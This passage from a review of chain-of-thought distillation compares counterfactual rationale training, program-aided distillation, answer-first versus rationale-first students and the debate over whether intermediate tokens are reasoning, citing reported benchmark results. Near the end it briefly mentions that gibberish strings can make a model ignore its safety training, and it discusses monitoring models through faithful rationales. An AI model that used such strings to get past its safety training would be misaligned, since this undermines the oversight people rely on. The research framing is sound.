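Other researchers address the same shortcut without training students to follow false arguments. *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (2024) splits training into two linked steps with separate objectives. With ChatGPT as teacher and LLaMA-2 as student, it reports more faithful students and better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. If that holds up, much of the benefit may come from training the step from rationale to answer separately, even without rationales for wrong answers. *QCRD* (2024) keeps bad rationales but uses them as negative examples. Some are teacher rationales that lead to a different answer from most of the teacher's others, and some come from earlier versions of the student.

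*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) departs furthest from SCOTT, which it uses as a baseline. It trains a LLaMA-7B student to correct faulty rationales as well as to answer questions, and gives the two tasks equal weight. SCOTT instead trains the student to follow a faulty rationale to the wrong answer, which makes the rationale's influence easy to see and control. A student that corrects the error would be more useful to most people, but if it did so without writing the correction down, it would look unfaithful on every test that inserts a false rationale and checks whether the answer changes.

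## The view that rationales should be programs that a computer can run

Counterfactual training gives a student a reason to use its rationale, but it can't guarantee that the student will. Other researchers get a guarantee by replacing the prose with code. The student writes a short program, a Python interpreter (the software that runs code in the Python language) executes it, and the program's output is the answer. For the library question, the program might be:

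```python
shelves = 4
books_per_shelf = 12
lent_out = 9
result = shelves * books_per_shelf - lent_out
```

The interpreter returns 39. If someone changes the 12 to 13, it returns 43. The student can't write this program and then answer 37, because the interpreter produces the answer.

If rationales are programs, developers can run each of the teacher's programs before training and discard those that crash or return the wrong answer. The interpreter also does the arithmetic, so a program can't contain a false calculation like "4 × 12 = 47". Running the student's program to produce its answer also guarantees that the answer depends on the rationale. Developers can have cleaner training data without this guarantee, or the reverse. They could filter the teacher's programs and then train a student that answers without running anything, or they could run the programs of a student trained on unfiltered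 code.

The guarantee about the student's behaviour covers only the step from program to answer. A student that had learned to associate shelf problems with 39 could write `result = 39`, and its answer would depend entirely on that line. More realistically, a student might multiply whenever a question contains the word "each". Its program would show that it multiplied, but not that the word was the reason. SCOTT leaves a similar gap, since its student can choose a conclusion by a shortcut and then copy it. The gap is smaller with programs because they normally have to spell out the numbers and operations.

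The idea began as a way of prompting large models. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2023) had a model break each problem into runnable steps, then used an interpreter to run them and compute the answer. On GSM8K, the code-writing model Codex scored 15 percentage points higher with this method than the larger PaLM did with prose reasoning.

### Program-aided Distillation

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to small students in *PaD* (Program-aided Distillation). They thought prose rationales that reach the right answer through wrong steps held small students back. They posted the paper in May 2023 and substantially revised it in March 2024.

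Their teacher is gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. They show it four questions with hand-written programs, followed by a new question from GSM8K's training set, and it writes a program in the same style. They do this eight times with different examples, so a question can have several different solutions.

One GSM8K question is about a box on a scale. Ken adds jelly beans until the box weighs 2 pounds, then enough brownies to triple the weight, then another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and finally enough gummy worms to double the weight again. A program for it could look like this:

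```python
def solution():
    weight = 2
    weight = weight * 3   # brownies
    weight = weight + 2   # more jelly beans
    weight = weight * 2   # gummy worms
    return weight
```

The weight goes from 2 to 6, 8 and 16, and the interpreter returns 16. This matches the answer in the dataset, so the filter keeps the program. If the teacher had written `weight + 3` for the brownies, the weight would have gone from 2 to 5, 7 and 14, and the filter would have discarded the program. It would also have discarded a program that crashed because of a misspelled variable.

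About 75% of the teacher's programs ran and returned the right answer, and fewer than 10% had Python syntax errors. One round of prompting produced 5,906 usable programs, and all eight rounds together produced 45,981.

Zhu and colleagues then fine-tune the student to write the program from the question, using the ordinary token-by-token loss. The students are CodeT5 models with 60, 220 and 770 million parameters, which had already been trained on large amounts of code. At test time the student writes a program and the interpreter runs it.

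The revised method adds repair training, in which Zhu and colleagues inject errors into correct programs and train the student to fix them. This makes sense because ordinary training never shows the student a mistake. But the correct answer isn't available at test time, so the interpreter can only detect programs that crash. If the student writes the version that returns 14 pounds, the program runs normally and nothing in the output suggests that it needs repair.

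The revised method also searches for a good program one line at a time. The student proposes several candidates for the next line, and the search favours those that are closest in meaning to the question. To measure closeness, a separate model converts the question and the line into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the score is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

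A value near 1 means that the two texts are about similar things. Zhu and colleagues call a line with a high score faithful, meaning faithful to the question. The score does not measure whether the answer depends on the line.

The score rewards relevance more than correctness. `weight * 3` and `weight + 3` differ by one character, so they would probably score about the same. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure whether one step follows logically from the last, and leave this to future work. Their example of the search also doesn't show that it improves on ordinary generation. The question asks how many of 7,995 cookies are chocolate chip if 2,595 are rainbow and 3,075 are oatmeal. They mark the program from ordinary generation as a failure that returned 0, but the program they print subtracts correctly and would return 2,325, as does the one found by the search.

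### Faulty programs that return the right answer

Running a program and checking its answer does not catch every fault, because a faulty program can return the right answer. If a question asks how many pens are in 2 boxes of 2, a program that computes 2 + 2 returns 4 and passes the check, although the student should learn to multiply here. A program consisting only of `return 4` also passes. Zhu and colleagues wrongly conclude that running the code catches all faulty programs, because they divide them into only two kinds: those that break Python's grammar and those that return a wrong answer.

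Errors can also cancel out in longer programs. Here is a faulty solution to the question about Ken's box:

```python
def solution():
    weight = 2
    weight = weight + 3 * weight   # brownies
    weight = weight * 2            # gummy worms
    return weight
```

The program adds three times the current weight instead of tripling it, and it leaves out the second helping of jelly beans. The weight still goes from 2 to 8 to 16, which is the correct answer, so the filter keeps the program. If the box had started at 3 pounds, the correct program would have returned 22 and this one 24.

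A real example is a program that Zhu and colleagues wrote by hand to prompt the teacher. In the problem it solves, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses, and the question is how many years pass before its owner starts earning money. The program counts the years until the earnings reach the cost, then adds one. Its answer, 13, is correct only because the earnings reach exactly $90 after 12 years. If the tree cost $91, the owner would still come out ahead in year 13, but the program would return 14.

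Other hand-written examples have errors that the filter would have caught. One question asks how far each of two trains travelled, and the program returns their combined distance, 460 miles, instead of 230. Another asks the price of a pair of boots, but the program paired with it calculates somebody's age. In a question about people flipping a coin, the program leaves out one person who flipped it and returns "yes" when the answer is "no". It seems nobody checked the programs' outputs against the known answers before giving these examples to the teacher.

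The filter's second test compares the final answer with the known one, as developers do when they filter prose rationales. The interpreter also detects crashes and ensures that the arithmetic is right. Most of the faulty programs that pass the filter should therefore be ones that run the wrong calculation without arithmetic errors.

Zhu and colleagues' breakdown of the teacher's errors counts only crashes and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many faulty programs got through. The number probably depends on the type of question. When the answer could be almost any number, a faulty program will rarely hit it by chance. But the revised paper also trains students on the coin-flip questions, where the answer is always yes or no. If the two are equally common, a program that ignores the question and returns "yes" will pass half the time. Many programs that leave people out will also pass, because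 missing two flips doesn't change the answer.

Programs allow a stronger test than the one PaD uses. Since the teacher often writes several programs for the same question, a developer could change the same number in all of them and see whether they still agree. With the tree at $91, the faulty program would return 14 and correct ones would return 13. Nobody would have to work out the new answer, though the test wouldn't catch a mistake that every program contained. This would be much harder with prose, because someone would have to rework each argument. I think this is a better reason for using programs than the basic filter.

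### How well the students did

The table gives each student's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Student | Standard fine-tuning | PaD, first version | PaD, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 billion parameters | 3.8% | 27.2% | 32.2% |
| 0.22 billion | 6.3% | 36.3% | 39.4% |
| 0.77 billion | 7.5% | 39.2% | 44.9% |

These were good results for such small models in 2023. Even in the first version, the largest student did far better than the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which scored 17.8%. The teacher, though, scored 72.9%. The students trained only on GSM8K but also improved on three other sets of arithmetic word problems. The largest went from 0 to 79.2% on MultiArith.

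Comparing PaD with the standard baseline does not test programs against prose rationales. Zhu and colleagues describe the baseline only as regular fine-tuning on about 7,400 examples, roughly the size of GSM8K's training set, and list it separately from methods that train on chains of thought. They don't state what the baseline students learned to write, but it was most likely just the final answer. If so, these students had to produce the answer directly, while the PaD students could write out steps and leave the arithmetic to the interpreter.

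The PaD students also had about six times as many training examples, but this explains only part of the gap. The smallest student still scored 19.6% when trained on a single round of 5,906 programs, which was fewer examples than the baseline had. It scored 30.6% in the same comparison when trained on all 45,981.

It's harder to tell how much each other component contributed. In the first version's ablation, which compares students with and without parts of the method, most of the improvement comes from the programs. A minor boost comes from self-distillation, in which a trained student becomes the teacher for its own next round of training. The revised version moves self-distillation to an appendix because it helped only some of the models. The revised scores are 3.1 to 5.7 points higher than the original scores, which gives a rough idea of what repair training and search added. But the first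 version reports both 27.2% and 30.6% for the smallest student, so a difference of this size could have other causes.

The revised paper's title claims that program-aided distillation can teach small models to reason better than fine-tuning on chains of thought. In the first version, the closest comparison at the same size is a T5 student that scored 7.05% after training on about 7,400 prose examples, against 19.6% for the student with a single round of programs. The prose result is a little doubtful, because another table in the paper gives it as 13.1% and the work it cites is about supporting answers with quotations. The other comparisons are with students from earlier work that trained on 130,000 prose examples:

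| Approximate size | Prose rationales | PaD, first version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion parameters | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| 0.76 billion | 20.2% | 39.2% |

These gaps are large, but the students differ in more than the form of their rationales. The PaD students started from a model already trained on code, and an interpreter did their arithmetic. The interpreter alone could matter a lot, since Magister and colleagues' results suggest that adding a calculator can raise accuracy by 16 points. A fair test of prose against programs would give the prose student a calculator too.

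After training with PaD, the largest student's score on Big-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 difficult tasks that tests general ability, fell from 28.1 to 1.9. Zhu and colleagues think that a small model can master only a few abilities, so improving one weakens the others. However, standard fine-tuning reduced the same model's score to 1.1, so the programs can't be the main cause, and training only on maths problems seems to be enough to cause the drop.

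The loss of general ability may also be smaller than it looks. Many BBH tasks offer only a few options, so random guessing would score well above 2%. A student that has learned to respond to every question with a maths solution might fail only because it no longer answers in the expected form.

### Running the code and merely writing it

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it. On 40 algorithmic tasks, they compared a model that reasoned in prose, one that wrote code and predicted its output itself, and one that wrote code for an interpreter to run. Running the code in the interpreter beat prose by 31.6 percentage points, while having the model simulate it beat prose by only 0.15.

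In this setting, nearly all of the advantage came from reliable execution and almost none from the notation. Tong and colleagues did not test distilled students, though, and programs might still be easier for a small student to learn. Zhu and colleagues argue that they should be, since Python allows fewer ways to express a step than ordinary language. They found that a student trained on half the programs wrote grammatical code about as often as the teacher. But grammatical code can still do the wrong calculation, so this doesn't show that the reasoning itself is easier for the student.

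A student that writes a program without running it also has no guarantee that its answer will match the program's output. *Efficient End-to-End Visual Document Understanding with Rationale Distillation* (Zhu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) provides an example from small models that answer questions about images of documents. For questions about charts, a 282-million-parameter student writes out the chart's data as a table, then a short program, and then its own answer. The researchers wanted to avoid external tools at test time, so they normally left the program unexecuted. When they ran the valid programs with a calculator and took a vote over several outputs, accuracy on the harder, human-written questions rose by a further 3.3 points. Voting alone had added only 0.3. The student must therefore sometimes have written a correct program and then given a different answer.

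Zhu, Agarwal and colleagues also trained the student to ignore bad rationales, which is the opposite of what SCOTT does. They gave it another student's rationales, including poor ones, and trained it to give the correct answer anyway. On questions about infographics, where the rationales were extracts of text rather than programs, this raised the score from 36.7 to 40.1. This makes sense if the aim is accuracy, because a small student will often write bad rationales, but it also trains the student to give correct answers that don't follow from its rationale. When the answer is the output of the student's program, the rationale is guaranteed to be faithful, but the student can't recover in this way if the program is wrong.

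### Questions that are hard to write as code

Arithmetic word problems suit programs unusually well, because most of the work consists of choosing operations and applying them to numbers in the question. PaD's other training tasks, following coin flips and joining the last letters of words, are also easy to write as code. It is much less clear what a program should do with a question like whether jackrabbits fear the European wildcat. It might be:

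```python
predators = ["coyote", "eagle", "bobcat"]
result = "yes" if "European wildcat" in predators else "no"
```

This program runs, and the answer depends on it. But the reasoning that matters is in the list, and the interpreter cannot check whether the list is true or complete. Writing the rationale as code makes the last step exact, but that step was already trivial. A student could also choose its answer by a shortcut and then write a list that produces it.

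*CoT-RAG* (2025), which combines reasoning with retrieved documents, makes a similar criticism of prompting with code. It credits the approach with good results in mathematics, citing an average of 64.2% on GSM8K for a method that runs symbolic reasoning, compared with 46.6% for one that uses prose. But it argues that code prompts work poorly for general reasoning and for specialist subjects outside mathematics.

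One response is to use code only where it helps. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let models alternate between prose and running code. With this method, three of four ordinary language models did better on average across eight tasks than matched models that reinforcement learning had trained to reason at length in prose. They also used tokens more efficiently. The ordinary models learned the method from as few as five practice problems in the prompt, so this was not distillation. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) applies a related approach to small students.

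Mixing programs with prose lets the student answer a wider range of questions but weakens the guarantee that its answer follows from its rationale. If the student writes its final answer in prose after reading the program's output, it can ignore that output.

### Turning program runs back into prose

Another response is to use programs only to produce the training data. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2024) do this in *Fact* for students that answer questions about images. Their teacher writes a program that calls existing vision tools, for instance to find and count the dogs in a picture. The researchers run the program, keep it if it returns the right answer, and convert a record of the run into a prose rationale.

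The conversion takes three steps. Pruning removes parts of the program that didn't run, such as the branch of an "if" statement whose condition was false. Merging condenses repetition, so a loop that counts to eight leaves only the final count. Bridging fills gaps between the remaining statements. The researchers trained a small model to detect missing links between sentences by showing it articles with their sentences in the original order and shuffled. A larger language model then writes the missing text.

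Gao and colleagues also filter finished rationales by whether they help models that don't use programs. They give each rationale to existing models and add a point if a wrong answer becomes right, subtract one if it stays wrong, and add nothing if the answer was right both times. They discard rationales with a negative score.

Students trained on answers and rationales were more accurate than students trained on the same data without the rationales. For the 3-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo, the rationales raised accuracy from 30.9% to 32.4% on GQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning about an image, and from 65.9% to 70.1% on simple counting questions.

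Checking the programs' answers was not enough to produce these gains. Students trained on prose from correct programs, without the later editing and filtering, scored 30.8% on GQA, about the same as students trained on answers alone, though they did slightly better at counting. Gao and colleagues also report that training on programs that passed the answer check worked better than training on unfiltered programs, but their scores for unfiltered programs are identical to the untrained model's on every test, so this comparison is unreliable. Of the three editing steps, pruning helped most, adding 0.8 points on GQA when used alone, while merging and bridging added 0.2 each.

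Pruning may remove reasons as well as clutter. Suppose a program decides whether a man is wearing a hat or a helmet by looking for a hat, and returns "helmet" if it doesn't find one. The failed search is its only reason for the answer, but pruning could remove it, because Gao and colleagues say that a rationale should explain why something is so and not why something else isn't. Bridging adds sentences that correspond to nothing the program did. The final text is therefore an edited account of the program's run, and the interpreter has checked only the program.

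Gao and colleagues call these rationales faithful because the program's steps produced its answer. The student's rationales aren't faithful in this sense, because the student never runs a program. Gao and colleagues train it with Hsieh and colleagues' two-task method, in which the rationale can't affect the answer.

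## The view that rationales help training without serving as the student's reasoning

According to a third view of rationale distillation, a teacher's rationales only need to give the student more to learn from during training, and the student can leave them out afterwards. For example, the students that Gao and colleagues trained on edited program records got better at answering questions about images, even though the students' rationales could not affect their answers.

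The loss of an answer-first student shows how this could work. For a question $x$ with answer $y$ and rationale $r$, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(r \mid x, y)$$

A student trained on answers alone has only the first term in its loss. The second term trains the student to explain the answer, which can improve its answers only through the parameters that both tasks share.

For example, one question in QuaRel, a dataset about physical comparisons, is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. If the training text is just "B", the student learns that one letter goes with one question. If the student must also predict words like "strength" and "throw", training pushes its internal representation of the question to include strength, which it can then use when it picks the answer. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) gives a similar explanation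 for larger models, which compute information for later words while still producing the current one.

On this view, a student that ignores its rationale when answering loses nothing, because training on rationales has already helped it. Requiring it to be faithful would also have drawbacks. A rationale-first student must write out its reasons every time, and a small mistake in them can spoil an answer it would otherwise have got right. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, found that answer-first students, which can stop after the answer, ran at least 50 times faster. They also retrained SCOTT's students to answer first, and accuracy rose in six of eight comparisons, although a counterfactual rationale can't steer an answer that comes before it. A student that shows no rationale can't mislead anyone with a false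 one, but nobody can check or correct its reasons either.

### Scrambled rationales and a few key words

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024). The teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, each with roughly one to two billion parameters. The datasets were CommonSenseQA; OpenBookQA, which has elementary-science questions with four options; and QuaRel, which has questions with two. The table gives accuracy in the order GPT-2 / Phi-1.5 / Gemma-2B.

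| Training text | CommonSenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 / 67.8 / 68.5 | 60.2 / 56.8 / 58.2 | 59.1 / 76.8 / 73.4 |
| Rationale first | 67.2 / 70.8 / 70.6 | 69.7 / 63.5 / 65.9 | 66.3 / 80.0 / 74.9 |
| Answer first | 70.9 / 72.6 / 72.6 | 70.3 / 72.5 / 68.9 | 71.0 / 81.4 / 78.2 |
| Rationale first, shuffled | 34.6 / 19.4 / 25.8 | 41.6 / 38.8 / 35.2 | 32.9 / 45.3 / 20.5 |
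| Answer first, shuffled | 69.6 / 72.2 / 71.1 | 70.2 / 69.5 / 67.3 | 70.6 / 81.0 / 76.5 |
| Answer first, 15 key words | 71.3 / 74.8 / 73.9 | 74.9 / 71.5 / 68.1 | 71.3 / 82.7 / 79.0 |
| Answer first, 15 words similar to the answer | 63.8 / 67.9 / 69.1 | 60.0 / 56.2 / 58.9 | 59.9 / 75.5 / 72.1 |

Rationales helped in either order, but more when they came after the answer. GPT-2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 63.1% without rationales to 67.2% with the rationale first and 70.9% with the answer first. OpenBookQA and QuaRel have only about 500 test questions each, so a single difference of two or three points could be noise, but the answer-first student was ahead in all nine comparisons.

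Wadhwa and colleagues then shuffled the words of each rationale before training. No answer-first student lost more than three points on any dataset, and answer-first GPT-2 still scored 69.6% on CommonSenseQA. The rationale-first students lost between 25 and 54 points, and rationale-first GPT-2 fell to 34.6% on CommonSenseQA.

Wadhwa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced between 10% and 90% of each rationale's tokens with a marker for a missing word. Masking up to about 20% did little harm, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. At 60%, the rationale-first student was worse than one trained without rationales. The answer-first student kept some of its advantage over answer-only training until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, then fell to the answer-only level.

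Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone could explain the rationale-first gains by training GPT-2 to write a fixed number of meaningless placeholder tokens before the answer. Accuracy rose, sometimes substantially, as the number of tokens increased to about 11, then levelled off and eventually declined. It never exceeded the accuracy of GPT-2 trained on real rationales, so extra computation is at most part of the explanation. Extra computation can't explain any of the answer-first gains, because an answer-first student writes nothing before its answer.

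If word order doesn't matter, perhaps only a few of the words do. To find them, Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the rationale first and measured how strongly each token influenced its answer, using a method called integrated gradients. The method starts from a neutral input $x'$, such as a row of zeros, and moves in $p$ small steps to the real input $x$. At each step it measures how much the model's output $f$ responds to a small change in token $i$. It averages these responses and multiplies by the distance travelled:

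$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \frac{k}{p}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

The paper prints $k/m$ inside the brackets, apparently by mistake. The average rationale had 36.3 tokens, and Wadhwa and colleagues kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens. For the baseball question, these were "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster". Answer-first students trained on such fragments matched or beat those trained on full rationales in seven of nine comparisons, and shuffling the fragments made little difference.

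The choice of words mattered. Words that crowdworkers picked as important in about 2,000 QuaRel rationales produced smaller gains than automatically selected words. GPT-2 reached 67.1% with the crowdworkers' words and 71.3% with the automatic selection. Words that merely tend to appear in the same contexts as the answer produced almost no gain. The useful words seem to be those that connect the question to the answer, as "strength" connects bodybuilders to fast pitching.

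Wadhwa and colleagues also used a technique that reads off GPT-2's provisional answer at each layer. For 80% of the questions that every version of the model got right, the answer-first student gave the right answer a probability above 0.6 by layer 32, whereas the answer-only student did not reach this level until layer 44. This fits the idea that rationales improve how the student processes the question.

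Chen and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which they call an error amplifier. In their account, when an answer-first student gets the answer wrong, it then justifies the wrong answer, so its rationale differs more from the teacher's. This raises the loss on hard questions, and training concentrates on them. They found that the gap in loss between questions the student got right and those it got wrong widened during training. But in their formula the student predicts the rationale after reading the correct answer, so it never justifies its own wrong answer during training. The wider gap may only mean that the same questions are hard for the student to answer and to explain.

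### What the collapse after shuffling shows

Answer-first students ignore their rationales by construction, because they answer before writing them. The results suggest that rationale-first students do use theirs. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained on answers alone, but 34.6% when trained to write scrambled rationales before answering. If it had ignored its own text and answered from the question, the two scores should have been about the same. Training on scrambled text can't explain the drop, because answer-first students trained on the same text were nearly unaffected. Only the rationale-first student had to write such text before it could answer.

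This shows that the text affected the answer, but not that the student normally reasons through it. Guessing on QuaRel would give 50%, yet all three students scored below that after shuffling, and Gemma-2B scored 20.5%. Many outputs probably contained no valid answer, so part of the drop in accuracy came from students failing to finish. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this happen with heavy masking, when students often wrote missing-word markers until they reached the length limit.

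The wording of the rationales also complicates the comparison. Wadhwa and colleagues gave the teacher the correct answer, and the example rationales in its prompts all open with a phrase like "The answer is B because". The teacher's rationale for the baseball question does too. If most rationales follow this pattern, the rationale-first student also names its answer within a few words and then justifies it. Both orders would then be answer-first in practice, and the experiment would provide little evidence about students that work towards an answer.

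Results from other studies support this suspicion. Chen and colleagues found that rationale-first training lowered CommonSenseQA accuracy by 18 points for one student and 20 for another, compared with training on answers alone. Ho and colleagues had earlier found a drop of 19 points. In a study by Wadhwa and colleagues, however, rationale-first students gained two to four points on the same dataset, perhaps because they stated their answers at the start.

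### Answer-first training and multi-step arithmetic

All three datasets consist of short multiple-choice questions that require little computation. One question, for example, mainly requires knowing that bodybuilders are strong. In arithmetic, by contrast, each step may need the result of the one before. An answer-first student has to finish the whole calculation in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, whereas a rationale-first student can write down an intermediate result such as 48 and then subtract 9 from it. Answer-first training might get a student through two or three steps, but the student should still fail on a long enough problem, however good the training signal is.

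The experiments with small students can't settle this. Chen and colleagues trained GPT2-Large and T5-Large, both under a billion parameters, on 12 tasks, six of them arithmetic. Answer-first training did better on most tasks, but on GSM8K the rationale-first students were slightly ahead, at 7.0% against 6.6% for GPT2-Large and 6.1% against 5.9% for T5-Large. Neither model learned to solve GSM8K problems in either order. Chen and colleagues conclude that complex questions need reasoning before the answer, and they added a module that chooses the order for each question. The resulting students did at least as well as those trained in either fixed order on all 12 tasks.

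Sin and colleagues provide a more current test, with ten open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 3,500 maths problems and counted only the loss on the justification that follows the answer, leaving out the answer itself. If direct answers still improve, the justification must be responsible. They did improve on some hard problems. Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters went from 16.0% to 24.6% on AMC 8, a school mathematics competition, compared with the untrained model answering directly. (Part of this gain came from a prompt that asks for a justification after the answer, which raises accuracy slightly even without training.)

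On GSM8K, however, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 1.7. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 solved only 36.0% of these grade-school problems after training. On the harder problems from the February round of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the best score was 11.8%. Sin and colleagues accept that such problems may still need reasoning before the answer.

Rationale-first students can do far better on multi-step sums. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a student with only half a billion parameters to write out its steps, and its accuracy on nested arithmetic expressions rose from 27% to between 58% and 89%, depending on the teacher. These scores aren't directly comparable with scores on GSM8K's word problems, but a student of that size probably couldn't evaluate the nested expressions in one pass. Some researchers are trying to train models to do the steps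 internally instead of writing them out, as in *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026).

Sin and colleagues also found evidence against the claim that a teacher's rationales enrich the training signal. They trained Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, on justifications from a stronger model and, separately, on its own. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 36.4% after training on the stronger model's justifications and 45.2% after training on its own. Before either training, it scored 37.8% when answering directly. Teachers' rationales may have enriched the signal for earlier students only because those students lacked the knowledge in them. Current models often have that knowledge already and may learn more from text in their own style. The comparison covered only one model, though.

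### How much students gain today

Kajitsuka and colleagues measured how much rationale distillation improves students that can already reason fairly well. They wanted to know whether the choice of teacher should depend on the capacity gap, the tendency of small students to learn less from much stronger teachers. Before comparing teachers, they checked whether distillation improved the students at all.

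Kajitsuka and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 5,000 rationales and tested them on five sets of math problems, from GSM8K to olympiad questions. In most configurations, the student scored lower than before training. They leave the cause open, but students trained with fewer parameter updates lost less on one of the tests, so some of the damage may come from moving too far from a well-tuned starting point. An earlier method that mixed rationales from two teachers had seemed to help, but it used a tenth as many updates as the method it had beaten, and most of its advantage disappeared once the settings matched.

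They then selected 15 tasks from Big-Bench Hard on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. The next table compares average accuracy on these tasks before and after rationale-first training. One teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, writes short rationales, and the other, QwQ-32B-Preview, writes long ones. The differences are approximate because the averages before training come from the published scores for each task and cover all the questions, while the averages after training cover only questions held back from training.

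| Student size | Before | After, short rationales | After, long rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23% | 47% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 35% | 67% | 68% |
| 3 billion | 48% | 76% | 77% |
| 7 billion | 67% | 83% | 83% |

These gains are large, but the tasks were chosen because they left a lot of room for improvement. Even among these 15 tasks, four or five did not improve consistently. On object counting, which fell just short of the 30-point threshold, the 7-billion-parameter student dropped from 82% to between 40% and 56%. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer small models probably start from higher scores, which would leave fewer tasks worth distilling. Kajitsuka and colleagues sensibly advise developers to test the student before training it.

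If the student does benefit, they recommend using the stronger teacher when the candidates differ substantially. Much of its advantage comes from solving more training questions, which gives the student more examples. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 training questions and the 14-billion-parameter one solved 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. The difference shrank to 3.25 points when the students trained only on questions that both teachers had solved, so on this task the number of rationales mattered much more than which teacher wrote them.

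None of this separates the effect of the rationales from the effect of simply training on the task, because Kajitsuka and colleagues did not train students on answers alone or on answers followed by rationales. On some tasks the written steps almost certainly help. In one task, for example, seven people repeatedly swap objects and the student must say who ends up with what. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 16% to at least 90% with every teacher. To answer directly, it would have to track all the swaps in one pass.

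### Whether intermediate text is reasoning at all

Text written before an answer can improve the answer without working as an argument for it. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue against describing such text as reasoning or thinking, and call it intermediate tokens instead. They accept that it raises accuracy but object to treating it as a readable record of how the model reached its answer. They consider that interpretation wishful and poorly supported, and they think it creates false confidence and sends researchers in unproductive directions.

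Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that the tokens don't have to mean anything, not that they never do. Models learn from human writing, so their text may look like human working by coincidence. The dispute is about whether the question and the tokens together lead logically to the solution, beyond changing the probabilities of the next words, not about whether models think as people do. The criticism excludes calls to outside tools, such as a program that an interpreter runs, because the tool must be able to process them.

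Much of the evidence from Kambhampati and colleagues comes from mazes. They trained models on the search records of A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, because a computer can check every step of each record. Writing a valid record was only loosely connected to finding a correct path, especially on mazes unlike those in training. Further training by reinforcement learning improved the paths without necessarily making the records more valid. The length of a record was also a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem. When the start and goal were in a space without walls, a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long records, sometimes until it reached its length limit. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite students that did well after training on deliberately wrong rationales.

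Two of their studies with people are closer to ordinary distillation. In one, students trained on DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering rationales were the most accurate, but people rated those rationales the least interpretable. In the other, people who saw a model's rationale or a summary of it were more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

As a tentative alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the tokens as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task $T$, an addition $A$ is useful if

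$$P(\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T + A) > P(\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T)$$

This condition does not require $A$ to be readable. For example, gibberish strings can make a model ignore its safety training. The paper concludes that developers should optimize the tokens for accuracy alone, even if the tokens stop looking like language, and that users should decide whether to trust a solution by checking it.

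The best reply is that a particular student's rationales may still be meaningful, even if rationales need not be in general. For instance, when a calculator evaluated the equations that Magister and colleagues' student wrote, it reached correct answers that the student had missed. There is also reason to expect meaningful rationales on long problems, because a model can carry out more sequential steps than its layers allow only by writing something down and reading it back. The text must then hold intermediate results in some form, and a student trained on readable steps has a readable form available.

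The maze results also concern validity, not faithfulness. They show that a valid record or a correct path often occurs without the other, but a path can still depend on an invalid record.

Researchers who want to monitor models by reading their rationales already call the link between text and answer fragile, and ask developers to preserve it. Kambhampati and colleagues take this as a concession, but a fragile link may be worth protecting, and optimizing the tokens for accuracy alone would probably weaken it. Their advice to check the solution works well for mazes, where a program can verify a path. It helps less with legal judgments or medical questions, where no such program exists and users may have little besides the stated reasons to go on. Their finding about trust is especially relevant there, because those users are also the least able to notice that a persuasive rationale has led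 to a wrong answer.

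## Must a rationale be correct for the student to learn from it?

Wang and colleagues prompt the teacher for rationales that support the answer, and Zhu and colleagues run the teacher's programs and discard the ones that fail. These steps make a student more accurate only if students learn less from wrong rationales than from correct ones. Even if students learn equally well from both, cleaning the teacher's text protects people who read the student's rationales, because a false statement can mislead a reader even when it doesn't affect the answer.

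Shuffling the words in the rationales barely hurt Wadhwa and colleagues' students, but those students gave their answers before writing any rationale. In four later studies, researchers corrupted the rationales used to train students that write the rationale first, and the results conflict. Kambhampati co-wrote three of the four and is the first author of the position paper against treating such text as reasoning.

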